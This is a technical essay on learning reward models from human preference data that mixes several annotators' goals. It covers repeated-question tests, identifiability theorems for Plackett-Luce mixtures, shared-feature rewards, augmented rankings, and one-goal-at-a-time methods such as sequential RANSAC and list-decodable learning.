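In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) coined the term "annotator misspecification" for a mismatch between how people actually choose and how the model assumes they choose. In their main example, one annotator likes iced coffee and another likes hot coffee. For each comparison, the developer picks one annotator at random, serves that person two coffees at random temperatures, and doesn't record which annotator it was. A model that assumes a single annotator learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither likes.

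A single person who likes both iced and hot coffee would almost always choose iced over lukewarm. In the mixed data, the lover of iced coffee makes the same choice, but the lover of hot coffee chooses lukewarm because it is less cold. Because their tastes aren't exact opposites, even anonymous comparisons contain some evidence that there are two annotators.

Dumoulin and colleagues repeated the test with sentences. Their simulated annotators were two language models, one trained on short sentences and the other on long ones. A third model, trained on a mixture of their choices, wrote medium-length sentences far more often than either annotator would. When all the choices came from one simulated annotator that favored both short and long sentences, the trained model learned to write both. The researchers separated the two coffee drinkers without knowing who gave which answer, but they had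 to specify that there were two, and the same approach failed on sentences.

When a model fits badly, the cause may be a second goal or a wrong assumption about how one person chooses. In another test, the simulated annotator chose between sentences according to how probable they were under a model trained on long sentences. It picked the short sentence over the long one about 97% of the time, because every extra word makes a sentence less probable. After a correction for length, it picked the short sentence 5% of the time. A developer who treated the uncorrected choices as preferences would have wrongly concluded that this annotator liked short sentences.

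### Errors that repeat

Someone with a second goal will disagree with the majority consistently, both across many related questions and when asked the same question again later. A random error on one question does not help predict the same person's next answer.

Suppose 20% of the answers to each of two questions go against the majority. This may be because everyone makes random errors at that rate, or because 20% of people have a different goal and answer without error. If each person answers both questions, the two explanations predict very different results.

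| One person's two answers | Random errors | Minority with another goal |
|---|---|---|
| Both with the majority | 64% | 80% |
| One with, one against | 32% | 0% |
| Both against the majority | 4% | 20% |

The correlation between a person's two answers is 0 if the errors are random and 1 if a minority has a second goal. With only one answer per person, both explanations predict the same 20%.

Evidence of a second goal has to come from a consistent pattern in individual people's answers. Everyone makes more errors on some questions, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Disagreement concentrated on a few prompts is therefore weak evidence of a second goal, unless the same people dissent each time.

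A simple test is to ask a group of people the same question twice, with other questions in between and the two options in reversed order. Let p be the share of all answers that favour A, and c the share of people who change their answer. If everyone has the same probability of choosing A and each answer is independent, c should be about 2p(1 − p). The correlation between first and second answers is

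φ = 1 − c / [2p(1 − p)].

If answers split 70/30 because everyone is equally hesitant, 42% of people should change their answer when asked again, but nobody should if the split comes from two groups who are each sure of their answer. For a 50/50 split, the figures are 50% and 0%. Real results usually fall between these extremes. With 60% of people like Ana and 40% like Ben, 21% would change their minds about the top and bottom shelves, compared with 49% if everyone had the same slight preference, so φ would be 0.57. A hundred people are more than enough to detect this difference, since the standard error of c is about five percentage points.

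A positive φ shows that people differ, but they may differ only in reliability. If half of them pick the better option 90% of the time and the other half flip a coin, φ is 0.19 even though nobody has a second goal. Asking each person more questions can help tell a second goal apart from carelessness. People who share the majority's goal go against the majority at most half the time, however careless they are, so at most 1 in 32 of them (3%) will do so on all five of five questions. But if 20% of people disagree with the majority as strongly as Ben disagrees with Ana about the top and bottom shelves, about 11% of all participants will go against the majority on all five.

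Survey researchers have repeated questions in this way for decades. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a 2026 paper, cites a 1964 study by Converse that found low correlations between people's answers at different times on several political issues. The paper found similar instability in human feedback for AI. One annotator in the PRISM dataset rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. When the same person rated two near-identical items, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings whose pairs were less closely matched.

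These errors also skewed toward lower ratings. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. A method that relies only on correlation across questions could misclassify the inconsistent annotators as a group with a more permissive goal. Repeating the questions guards against this, because an annotator with a settled permissive view should give similar ratings the second time.

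Repeated answers can mislead in other ways. People who remember their first answer may repeat it, which makes them look more certain than they are, so rewording the question is safer. Someone who always reads "helpful" in their own way will also pass any test of consistency, as the same paper points out. If one person has two goals, like the driver who is sometimes in a hurry, their answers will agree within a session but may change between sessions. A developer who suspects this should repeat questions both within and between sessions.

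The main obstacle is that the necessary data rarely exist. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that in most widely used feedback datasets, the same person seldom rates the same output twice. It suggests that asking annotators to rate even a small subset of items again would be informative. For developers who can't go back to their annotators, identifiability theorems specify which other kinds of data would be enough.

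## When do the data determine the separate goals?

Suppose a learner has unlimited pairwise comparisons of the three shelves but doesn't know who made them. The comparisons give three numbers: how often the top shelf beats the middle, the middle beats the bottom, and the top beats the bottom. A mixture of two modes has five unknowns, two reward gaps for each mode and one mixing share, so the three numbers generally can't determine them.

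For Ana and Ben, who supply 60% and 40% of the answers, the three win rates are 54.6%, 54.6% and 57.6%. Now take two people with milder preferences who each supply half the answers. One has rewards of 1.44, 0.72 and 0 for the top, middle and bottom shelves, and the other has rewards of 0, 0.32 and 0.64. Their win rates match Ana and Ben's to within a tenth of a percentage point, and a few more decimal places in the rewards would make the match exact. More comparisons don't help distinguish the two pairs, because they only measure the same three win rates more precisely.

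A mixture is identifiable if no other set of modes and shares gives each possible answer the same probability as that mixture does. Listing the same modes in a different order doesn't count as another set. If a mixture isn't identifiable, no algorithm can recover it, even with unlimited data.

Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, distinguish two versions of identifiability. Strict identifiability requires that no mixture with a given number of modes be ambiguous. Generic identifiability allows ambiguous mixtures if rewards and shares drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of producing one. Similarly, two lines drawn at random in a plane cross with probability one, even though parallel lines exist.

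### An example with four responses

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which even rankings of three responses do not determine the separate goals. In one population, half the people rank four responses A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C, all without error. In a second population, half rank them A, B, D, C and half rank them B, A, C, D. If each person ranks only three of the responses, the two populations give identical data.

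| Responses shown | ABCD and BADC | ABDC and BACD |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | half ABC, half BAC | half ABC, half BAC |
| A, B, D | half ABD, half BAD | half ABD, half BAD |
| A, C, D | half ACD, half ADC | half ACD, half ADC |
| B, C, D | half BCD, half BDC | half BCD, half BDC |

The populations differ only in whether the people who prefer A to B are the same people who prefer C to D. Rankings of three responses can't show this difference because no set of three contains both pairs, but rankings of all four do.

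The match is exact only if nobody makes mistakes. Suppose instead that people follow the Plackett-Luce model, with exponentiated rewards of 8, 4, 2 and 1 from their favourite response to their least favourite. The ranking (A, C, D) then has a probability of 33.8% in the ABCD and BADC population and 31.2% in the other, because the frequency of mistakes depends on how far apart two responses are. This is weak evidence, since no ranking of three differs by more than 3.3 percentage points between the populations. When people rank all four responses, they put A over B and C over D, or reverse both pairs, 55.6% of the time in the first population and 44.4% in the second.

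### How many modes can rankings support?

Suppose everyone ranks the same m items in full, and each mode can give each item any reward. Zhao and colleagues proved that mixtures of k modes are not strictly identifiable when m is at most 2k − 1. So even full rankings of three shelves, which contain more information than pairwise comparisons, can't always determine two modes.

To see why, suppose everyone is indifferent between the middle and bottom shelves. We can then describe each mode by one number e, its probability of ranking the top shelf first. A ranking is informative only through the position of the top shelf, which comes second with probability

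2e(1 − e) / (1 + e).

In one population, 69.6% of people have e = 0.3 and 30.4% have e = 0.7. In another, 19.6% have e = 0.1 and 80.4% have e = 0.5. In both populations the top shelf comes first in 42.1% of rankings, second in 30.0% and last in 27.9%, so every full ranking has the same probability in both.

The general proof uses the same method. Within each mode, all items but one have equal rewards, so each mode yields a list of m probabilities, one for each position of the remaining item. Two rival mixtures of k modes involve 2k such lists. If 2k is greater than m, the lists must be linearly dependent, so some weighted sum of them is zero. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives two mixtures with the same probabilities. Zhao and colleagues show that the terms can be made to split evenly, with k on each side.

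This bound is tight for two modes, since full rankings of four or more items always determine them. Zhao and colleagues conjectured that it is also tight for more modes. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) still described strict identifiability for three or more modes as an open question.

Generic identifiability is much easier to achieve. Zhao and colleagues proved that k ≤ ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋! is sufficient when the number of items, m, is at least six.

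| Items ranked | Strict identifiability fails from | Generic identifiability holds up to at least |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 modes | 2 modes |
| 8 | 5 modes | 6 modes |
| 10 | 6 modes | 24 modes |
| 12 | 7 modes | 120 modes |

With eight items, both theorems apply to mixtures of five or six modes. Some of these mixtures are ambiguous, but almost all are identifiable.

The proof of the generic result treats one long ranking as three separate answers from the same person. Eight items can form groups of three, three and two. Under the Plackett-Luce model, once we fix the mode, the order within one group is independent of the order within the others. The groups have 6, 6 and 2 possible orders. By a 2009 theorem of Allman and colleagues, three independent answers with n₁, n₂ and n₃ possible values generically determine k modes if

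min(k, n₁) + min(k, n₂) + min(k, n₃) ≥ 2k + 2.

For six modes, both sides equal 14. For seven modes, the left side is still 14 but the right side is 16, so the proof no longer works.

A generic result is reassuring only if the true mixture is not close to an exception. In the known exceptions, one item stands out and the rest are equally good, and real feedback can come close to this. For example, annotators who care only about safety might see one harmful answer and seven equally harmless ones. A mixture near an exception is still identifiable in theory, but distinguishing it from other mixtures can take an enormous amount of data.

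Zhao and colleagues apply their results to a 2008 analysis by Gormley and Murphy, who fitted four modes to ballots from an Irish election and interpreted them as voting blocs. With five candidates, four modes are not strictly identifiable, and the generic theorem doesn't apply because it requires at least six. A different set of blocs might therefore fit the ballots equally well. Zhao and colleagues don't show that such a set exists, but they argue that anyone who interprets the blocs should address the possibility.

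People rarely rank every item, so Zhao and Xia studied shorter answers. In one type, people rank a given set of l₂ items. In another, they name their top l₁ choices from the whole list, in order. With both types, k modes are not strictly identifiable when l₁ + l₂ is at most 2k − 1, however many items there are. If nobody ranks given sets, the same condition applies with l₂ = 1. Their results for two modes and at least four items are below.

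| One anonymous answer per person | Are two modes strictly identifiable? |
|---|---|
| Comparisons of pairs | No |
| Rankings of three given items | No |
| Top two from the whole list | No |
| Top two from the whole list, plus comparisons of pairs | Yes |
| Top three from the whole list | Yes |
| Rankings of four given items | Yes |
| Favourites from sets of two, three and four items | Yes |

The last row shows that nobody has to produce a ranking at all. If A, B, C and D are the only options,

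P(A first, B second) = P(B is the favourite among B, C, D) − P(B is the favourite among A, B, C, D).

This works because B is the favourite among B, C and D exactly when B is the favourite overall or comes second to A. Different people can answer the two questions, so long as they come from the same population.

All these theorems assume that many people judge the same items. But in feedback for language models, each prompt has its own few responses, and often only one person judges them. Reward models can predict rewards for new responses only because they share parameters across responses instead of learning a separate reward for each one. This sharing also changes what the data can determine.

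### Rewards built from shared features

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) assumes, as Myers and colleagues do, that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that people differ only in their weights. Each person gives one anonymous answer.

They show that pairs don't always determine the distribution of weights. Their proof is the familiar case of two equally large groups with opposite weights. But they also restate a 2012 theorem from econometrics, by Fox and colleagues, under which it is enough for each person to pick a favourite from three or more responses. The theorem has three other conditions:

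- The features can vary freely in a region around zero.
- A person's weights are independent of the prompts and responses that the person sees.
- Extreme weights are rare enough that the averages of all powers of the weights determine their distribution, which is true of normal, uniform and exponential distributions.

The second condition fails if people write their own prompts, because someone who cares about legal accuracy will probably ask more legal questions.

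The theorem is consistent with the four-response example, in which even full rankings of three responses were not enough. In that example, each response can have any reward, so what people think of A and B implies nothing about any other response. The theorem relies on shared features, which let a learner observe the same weights in new combinations.

Suppose people prefer A to B because A is formal, and C to D because C is short. In one population, half of the people give formality and shortness a weight of 1 each, and the other half give both a weight of −1. In a rival population, half give formality 1 and shortness −1, and the other half do the reverse. Now offer everyone three responses, one that is both formal and short and two that are neither. The formal, short response has a reward of 2 or −2 in the first population, so people choose it with an average probability of

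½ · e² / (e² + 2) + ½ · e⁻² / (e⁻² + 2) = 0.425.

In the rival population its reward is 0 for everyone, and people choose it a third of the time. One choice per person is therefore enough to tell the two populations apart, given enough people. Pairwise comparisons wouldn't work here, because both populations would split 50/50 on every pair.

A third response helps because of the shape of the choice rule. For small reward gaps, the chance of preferring one of two responses is

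σ(u) = ½ + u/4 − u³/48 + …

There is no u² term, so pairs of similar responses show people's average weights but not how widely the weights are spread. If a response with reward u competes with two responses that have zero reward, the chance of choosing it is

e^u / (e^u + 2) = ⅓ + 2u/9 + u²/27 + …

The u² term doesn't cancel when groups want opposite things, so disagreement raises the average.

### Can anonymous pairs ever be enough?

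Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that binary comparisons are fundamentally insufficient for learning diverse preferences, whatever the size of the dataset. That conclusion is too strong if there are finitely many modes and the rewards are weighted sums of shared features. Let x be the difference in features between two responses. The pooled win rate is then

P(x) = α₁ · σ(w₁ · x) + … + α_M · σ(w_M · x),

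where the w's are the modes' weights. Each mode contributes an S-shaped curve whose direction and steepness depend on its weights. Curves with different directions or steepness are linearly independent, except that the curves of two exactly opposite modes add up to a constant. If x covers a whole region around zero, anonymous pairs therefore determine all the modes and shares, provided that no two modes are exact opposites and no mode is completely indifferent. Chidambaram and colleagues' opposite groups are an exception of just this kind, and so are Ana and Ben. For most other mixtures, pairs are enough in principle.

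In practice the evidence can be very weak. Suppose half of the people give a single feature a weight of 3 and half give it a weight of −1. In another population, 30% give it a weight of 3.51 and 70% a weight of −0.08, so most people barely care about it. When two responses differ by 0.5 on this feature, the win rates in the two populations are 59.8% and 59.9%, and a learner would need hundreds of thousands of answers to notice the difference. When the responses differ by 1, the win rates are 61.1% and 62.7%. Developers who want to separate goals should therefore include pairs with large differences. The argument also requires the logistic curve to be exactly right. If people occasionally press the wrong button, the curve flattens, and the fitted modes could be wrong.

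Chidambaram and colleagues used a simulation to compare choices between two phrases with choices among three. Each simulated person had weights on five personality traits and chose the phrase that suited them best. One set of weights was shared by 30% of people, the exact opposite weights by another 30%, and a third set by the remaining 40%. Everyone answered once. The researchers then fitted several language models jointly and tested the best one for each group. Accuracy for the two opposed groups was 51.5% and 55.0% with pairs, and 58.4% for both with choices among three. For the third group, it fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained on a large dataset with the true group labels reached 71% to 77%, so most of the achievable improvement was still missing. Part of the gain may also be unrelated to identifiability, since a choice among three provides more information than a choice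 between two.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of ranking length in a synthetic experiment. Each response was a list of k integers, and the c-th group ranked the lists by their c-th integer. They trained a small language model, Qwen-3-0.6B, to recover two, three or four groups from rankings of two to eight responses, then measured how often it assigned a new ranking to the correct group. When each ranking contained only two responses, accuracy for three and four groups was close to chance (33% and 25%), even with 100,000 comparisons. Accuracy rose with longer rankings, and the model recovered the groups when rankings contained more than 2k responses.

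Some errors are unavoidable with pairs, because several groups often give the same answer. But if the groups are equally large and the integers are independent, a learner given every group's reward function would be right 58% of the time with three groups and 47% with four. The trained model was right much less often.

Li and colleagues attribute the failure to non-identifiability. Their theorem, adapted from Zhao and colleagues, applies if every response can have any reward. In this experiment, however, each group's reward is one entry in the list. With three groups, the pooled win rate of one list over another is the fraction of positions in which it has the larger integer, so it jumps by a third whenever the order in one position flips. A learner restricted to weighted sums of the entries could find the groups from these jumps. The result is good evidence that a flexible model has trouble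 learning several modes from pairs, but weak evidence that the pairs didn't determine the modes.

### What better data buy

The easiest improvement is to record which answers came from the same person. In the four-response example, asking each person to compare both A with B and C with D would tell the two populations apart, although neither question helps on its own.

More generally, suppose there are two modes and each person compares three pairs that have no responses in common. Their answers have eight possible patterns, whose probabilities sum to 1, so the data supply seven free numbers. There are also seven unknowns, which are three win rates for each mode and one mode's share. By the theorem of Allman and colleagues, the answers generically determine all seven, since 2 + 2 + 2 = 2 · 2 + 2. Two questions per person would supply only three free numbers for five unknowns.

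Chidambaram and colleagues are more pessimistic about this approach. They consider recovering each person's weights from that person's answers alone, which requires at least as many different pairs as there are features. For a realistic reward model, that could mean thousands of questions. But if people fall into a few modes, the learner can pool everyone's answers, and each person needs to answer only enough questions to link them. This works only if each person keeps the same goal throughout, unlike the driver who is sometimes in a hurry.

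Asking people the same question again does less to identify the separate goals than asking a different one. If each person compares the same two responses three times, independently, the results determine both groups' win rates on that pair and their shares of the population. But they don't show which group on one pair corresponds to which group on another. With Ana and Ben, the learner could match the groups by size, because one group makes up 60% of the population on every pair. If the groups were the same size, the match would be ambiguous, as in the four-response example.

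Longer rankings link comparisons because one person makes all the comparisons in a ranking. Splitting rankings into pairs, as InstructGPT's developers did, is harmless when fitting one reward function. But a developer who then discards the record of which pairs came from the same ranking loses these links and is left with anonymous pairs. In an experiment by Li and colleagues with rankings of four responses, replacing the ranking model with one for pairs lowered accuracy from 75.0% to 71.6%, though results varied by almost 3 points between runs.

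### Can generated responses lengthen a ranking?

Longer rankings take more of people's time, so Li and colleagues lengthen existing rankings without asking anyone anything. For each prompt, a language model generates extra responses, and the method places them, in no particular order, below all the responses that people ranked. If a₁ to aₘ are the original responses from best to worst, the probability of the lengthened ranking is the product, for i = 1 to m, of

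exp(r(aᵢ)) / [exp(r(aᵢ)) + … + exp(r(aₘ)) + Z],

where Z is the sum of the exponentiated rewards of the generated responses.

Li and colleagues state that this makes k modes identifiable if there are at least two original responses and at least k generated ones, and the generated responses all have different rewards within each mode. But their proof concerns people who could put any response, generated or original, in their top m. In the actual data, the generated responses always come last.

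These placements can't contain information about the modes, because they are the same whoever did the ranking. Anyone could reconstruct them from the prompt and the original ranking. If two populations give the same original rankings, they will also give the same lengthened ones. In the four-response example, adding ten generated responses below every ranking of three would leave the two populations just as hard to tell apart.

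The formula leads to the same conclusion. For any rewards of the original responses, the lengthened ranking becomes most probable as Z approaches zero, which happens when the rewards of the generated responses fall without limit in every mode. Its probability then approaches the original Plackett-Luce probability. So if each response can have any reward, the best fit to the lengthened data has the same ambiguities as the best fit to the original data.

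The proposition also fails in one case even if people do rank the generated responses. Suppose there are two modes, two original responses A and B, and two generated responses G and H. Each person names a first and second choice, and everyone likes A, B and H equally. In one population, 71.9% of people put G first with probability 0.3 and 28.1% with probability 0.7. In another, 21.9% do so with probability 0.1 and 78.1% with probability 0.5. G comes first 41.25% of the time and second 26.25% of the time in both populations, and every possible pair of first and second choices has the same probability in both. G and H have different rewards in every mode, so the example meets all the conditions of the proposition. With three or more generated responses, this construction would give two of them equal rewards, which the conditions don't allow. The proof doesn't settle those cases either, because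 it counts the roots of a polynomial without showing that the polynomial isn't zero everywhere.

The method therefore also assumes that people in every mode would rank the generated responses last. Li and colleagues checked this on UltraFeedback, a dataset that ranks four responses to each prompt by helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. They scored the generated responses with a separate model for each criterion. Over 81% scored below the existing responses, and none was in the top two. The assumption is a fair approximation, but up to 19% of the placements are wrong. These may be the most informative cases, since a generated response that is better by one criterion and worse by another would help separate the criteria.

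A false or uninformative assumption about the modes can still improve a reward model. On UltraFeedback, average accuracy was 75.0% with generated responses and 70.7% without them. On Persona, a dataset of pairwise comparisons by simulated people with different demographic profiles, average accuracy rose from 59.6% with 12 responses in each lengthened ranking to 76.4% with 26. The most likely explanation is that the model learns from the extra responses what people in all modes prefer to the base model's output. Because the modes share a base model, this might make every mode's reward function more accurate.

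Li and colleagues also report that their method assigned 57.1% of Persona's comparisons to the correct one of twelve profiles, against less than 20% for earlier methods. The choices alone can't explain this accuracy. A comparison has only two possible answers, so if all twelve profiles were equally likely to have judged a given pair, no method could be right more than 2 times in 12 (17%). The prompts or responses must therefore differ between profiles in ways that help identify the profile. A model can exploit such differences without learning what each profile prefers.

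If annotators ranked the generated responses together with the original ones, the longer rankings would contain new information about the modes. Adding even one generated response would help, because an annotator who had already ranked three responses could place it among them to produce a true ranking of four.

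## How do methods that extract one goal at a time work?

Greedy extraction looks for the goal that explains the most answers, sets those answers aside, and repeats the search on the rest. The idea comes from computer vision, where programs often have to find several lines or flat surfaces in one scene. The basic tool is RANSAC (random sample consensus), which fits a single model to data that contain many irrelevant points.

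### Fitting one model to contaminated data

*Random Sample Consensus* (Fischler and Bolles, 1981) uses seven points to show why ordinary fitting fails on such data. Six lie close to a line and the seventh lies far from it. Least squares, the usual method, minimises the total squared error, so the stray point pulls the fitted line towards itself. Repeatedly dropping the worst-fitting point and fitting again does not help here, because it discards three good points in a row and keeps the stray one.

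RANSAC starts instead from as few points as possible and looks for others that agree with them:

1. Pick just enough points at random to determine a model, such as two for a line or three for a circle.
2. Calculate the model that these points determine.
3. Count the inliers, which are the points within a set tolerance of the model.
4. If there are enough inliers, refit the model to all of them by an ordinary method such as least squares, and stop.
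5. Otherwise, draw a new sample. After a set number of attempts, use the model with the most inliers or give up.

Seven points form only 21 pairs, so in the example a program can try every pair and find the line close to the six good points. Larger problems have too many possible samples to try them all. A sample is useful only if it consists entirely of inliers to one model. If w is the share of inliers in the data and s is the number of points in a sample, this happens with probability of about w^s. To draw at least one such sample with probability p, we need

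N = log(1 − p) / log(1 − w^s)

samples. With five points per sample and 99% confidence, N is 146 if half the data are inliers and 1,117 if a third are. The formula is slightly optimistic for small datasets, because each inlier we draw leaves fewer for the rest of the sample. *Learning piecewise-smooth dynamical systems* (2026), which still uses RANSAC to fit planes in many dimensions, gives the exact version. With 25 inliers among 50 points, it raises N from 146 to 182.

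The developer also has to choose the tolerance and the minimum number of inliers. Fischler and Bolles suggest measuring the average error in experiments and setting the tolerance one or two standard deviations above it. The minimum number of inliers should be high enough that a wrong model is unlikely to reach it by chance. If a wrong model fits any given point with probability below one half, they recommend at least five inliers beyond the original sample, since the chance of it fitting all five is then below about 3% (½⁵).

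### Repeating the search

When a scene contains several lines, the points on one line are outliers to all the others. Fouhey (2011), in *Multi-Model Estimation in the Presence of Outliers*, calls these pseudo-outliers, to distinguish them from gross outliers, which belong to no line. RANSAC tolerates both kinds, so it can find one line while ignoring the rest. Sequential RANSAC then removes the points that fit that line and runs RANSAC again on the remaining points.

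*Detecting Planar Homographies in an Image Pair* (Vincent and Laganière, 2001) describes a program that finds flat surfaces, such as walls, one at a time in two photographs of the same building. The program listed 12,619 possible matches between points in the two photographs, most of them wrong. Four correct matches on one wall determine how the whole wall moves between the photographs. After finding the first wall, the program removed that wall's matches, along with wrong matches in the same part of the image. It then found a second wall, supported by 102 of the remaining 7,270 matches. In another pair of photographs, it found all three walls even though fewer than 1.6% of the possible matches fitted any of them closely.

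Much of the program's speed came from the refitting step. On the first pair of photographs, a strict search took about 30,000 attempts to find a wall with 270 matches. Vincent and Laganière then let the program accept a rough first guess, which it found in 48 attempts. The program repeatedly refitted this guess with a very loose tolerance, then tightened the tolerance again, and ended with 374 matches.

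Removing inliers also makes the later searches easier. Suppose one model accounts for 60% of the points, another accounts for 30%, and the other 10% are gross outliers. Finding the smaller model in the full data takes 1,893 samples of five points. If the first round removes exactly the larger model's points, the smaller model accounts for 75% of the remaining points, and 17 samples are enough.

The first round needs fewer samples than the basic formula implies, because it can find any of the models. For W equally large models, Fouhey replaces w^s in the formula with W · w^s. If three models each account for a third of the data, 371 samples of five are enough to find any one of them, while finding a particular one takes 1,117.

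Developers use different rules for when to stop. Some stop after a known number of models, others when the best remaining model has too few inliers. Barath and Matas (2019), in *Progressive-X*, derive a more informative rule from the sampling formula. If R points remain unexplained after k samples, then with confidence p any model that the search has missed has at most

R · [1 − (1 − p)^(1/k)]^(1/s)

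inliers. With 400 points left, 1,000 samples of five and 99% confidence, the limit is 136 inliers. Ten times as many samples would lower it only to 86, so ruling out small models is expensive.

### From points to comparisons

There seems to be no published use of sequential RANSAC for learning rewards. Bıyık, for example, fits several people's rewards together as one mixture. The application to preference data below is therefore an illustration.

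The data points are comparisons in which a person chose one option over another. When rewards are weighted sums of known features, each candidate is a set of weights fitted to a small random sample of these comparisons. A comparison is an inlier if the candidate predicts it, which in the simplest version means that the weights give the chosen option the higher reward. The learner keeps the candidate with the most inliers, refits the weights to those inliers, removes them, and starts again with the remaining comparisons.

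For example, suppose people make 1,000 comparisons between ways of moving the banana that differ in speed and gentleness, with the differences spread evenly in all directions. People who care only about speed make 700 of the comparisons, with weights of 1 on speed and 0 on gentleness. People who want gentleness and mildly dislike speed make the other 300, with weights of −0.5 on speed and 0.87 on gentleness. Nobody makes mistakes. The two groups agree on a third of all pairs, so the first group's reward function predicts all 700 of its own comparisons and 100 of the other group's, or 800. No other weights predict as many, and the second group's weights predict only 533.

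With enough samples, the first round therefore ends close to the first group's weights and removes about 800 comparisons. Nearly all of the remaining 200 come from the second group. A second round can find weights that predict them, but the estimate will be less reliable because the first round also removed a third of that group's comparisons. The search then stops because almost no comparisons are left.

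A comparison contains less information than a point in an image. Two points determine a line, but a comparison only rules out about half of the possible weights. In the example, five inliers narrow the direction of the weights to a range of roughly 60 degrees on average, and ten narrow it to about 33. Larger samples give better candidates but are less likely to consist entirely of inliers. When 80% of the comparisons are inliers, a 99% chance of drawing at least one sample with only inliers takes 12 samples of five or 41 samples of ten. More features would require even larger samples, so it would probably help to accept a rough candidate and refit it repeatedly, as Vincent and Laganière did.

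Samples could be much smaller if people said how strongly they preferred an option, for example with the slider that Bıyık describes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a stated 73% chance of choosing one option over another means a reward gap of 1, which gives an exact equation for the weights. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that graded comparisons can determine a linear reward function when the number of behaviours compared is one more than the number of features, such as 14 behaviours for 13 features. But this is the best case, with well-chosen behaviours, and according to the paper, real datasets will probably need far more comparisons.

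Better sampling can reduce the work further. In 2004, Kanazawa and Kawakami chose the points in each sample from the same part of the image, since nearby points often lie on the same surface. Fouhey calculates that this could cut the number of samples needed in one problem from 147,364 to 467. For feedback, we could take all the comparisons in a sample from one annotator. If a third of annotators share a goal, never change it and answer without error, 12 samples of five comparisons are enough, instead of the usual 1,117. If 10% of their answers are wrong, 22 samples are enough.

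### Choosing what counts as an inlier

A learner should accept a candidate reward function only if it predicts well over half of the remaining comparisons. A reward function unrelated to people's goals still predicts about half of their comparisons by chance. If 200 comparisons are decided by coin flips, the best of 146 unrelated candidates will predict about 118 of them. Fischler and Bolles's rule of five extra inliers is unsuitable for comparisons because it assumes that a wrong model fits less than half of the data.

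Rankings make chance matches less common. A random ordering of four responses matches a given ranking with probability 1/24, compared with 1/2 for a pair. But people's own rankings also match their rewards less often. Ana produces her most likely ranking of the three shelves only 49% of the time, so a strict test would reject about half of her answers.

If the developer knows who gave each answer, the method can treat each annotator as one data point. We might count someone as an inlier if the candidate goal predicts at least eight of their ten answers. Someone who answers at random would pass this test 5.5% of the time, while someone who shares the goal and makes mistakes 10% of the time would pass 93% of the time. Removing an inlier would remove all of that person's answers, including those that people with other goals would also have given.

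If every inlier is a comparison that the candidate predicts correctly, the inliers contain no evidence of how often people with this goal make mistakes. Refitting then needs a penalty to keep the rewards finite, as it does when one option wins every comparison. The fitted weights can still show which options people prefer, but their size is weak evidence of how consistently people choose.

### Reweighting instead of deleting

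Deleting an answer treats its origin as certain, which it often isn't. Meek, Thiesson and Heckerman (2002), in *Staged Mixture Modeling and Boosting*, also add one model at a time, but they keep all the data and change how much each data point counts. When they add a new component to an existing mixture, the weight of a data point is

α · P_new / [α · P_new + (1 − α) · P_old],

where P_new and P_old are the probabilities of that data point under the new component and the existing mixture, and α is the new component's provisional share. The weight is therefore the probability that the data point came from the new component. The algorithm fits the component to the weighted data, updates its share, recalculates the weights, and repeats these steps. It leaves the earlier components unchanged.

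Suppose a learner already has Ana's rewards and adds a second mode with a provisional share of 40%. The new mode starts by giving all six rankings of the shelves the same probability. Ana's favourite ranking (top, middle, bottom) then gets a weight of 0.19, and the reverse ranking gets 0.82. The new mode therefore learns mainly from rankings Ana is unlikely to have given, but her favourite still counts a little because someone else may have given it.

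However, a learner wouldn't normally start with Ana's rewards. Meek and colleagues usually fit the first component to all the data with equal weights, which would produce a compromise between the goals if the feedback mixed several. RANSAC fits small samples, so it at least has a chance of finding a single goal in the first round. Meek and colleagues also tried re-estimating the earlier components after adding new ones, which takes more computation and makes the method close to joint fitting.

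The staged mixtures were designed mainly for accurate prediction. On images of handwritten digits, speech recordings and three classification datasets, they predicted new data better than a single, more complex model in all but three cases. For the digits, most of the improvement came from the first two components. Adding components one at a time can therefore describe varied data well, but the experiments didn't test whether the components match real groups.

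### Returning a short list

RANSAC draws many candidates and keeps the one with the most inliers, while list-decodable learning returns a short list of candidates. The approach dates from 2008, and Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) extended it to a wide range of problems in *Learning from Untrusted Data*. They assume only that a share α of the data comes from a source of interest. The rest can be anything, even data chosen by an adversary. A problem is (m, ε) list-decodably solvable if an efficient algorithm can output at most m answers, at least one of which is within ε of the truth.

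A list is necessary when α is one half or less. If half of the data come from Ana and half from Ben, nothing in the data shows which of them is the person of interest, but a list of two reward functions can include both. For any mixture, Charikar and colleagues treat one mode as the real data and all the others as fake. The guarantee doesn't depend on which mode we call real, so it applies to every mode with a share of at least α.

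We can make such a list with a method like RANSAC but without the counting step. If k data points from a single mode are enough to learn its reward function, we can draw about (1/α)^k random samples of k points and fit a candidate to each. When the mode's share α is one third and k is five, this gives 243 candidates. The probability that at least one sample comes entirely from the right mode is then 63%, and drawing 1,117 samples raises it to 99%, as before.

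Charikar and colleagues' own algorithm achieves much shorter lists, whose length grows only as a power of 1/α. It fits all the data at once and removes points that distort the result too much. If the task is to estimate the mean of a distribution whose standard deviation is at most σ in every direction, their guarantee for shares up to one half is an error of order

σ / √α,

up to logarithmic factors. The error bound for a mode with a ninth of the data is therefore about 1.5 times the bound for a mode with a quarter. The bound does not shrink as the dataset grows. The method can also sort the data points of a mixture into their modes if the modes' means are further apart than roughly this distance, even when the data also contain points chosen by an adversary. According to Charikar and colleagues, this nearly matches the best efficient methods that use assumptions about every mode.

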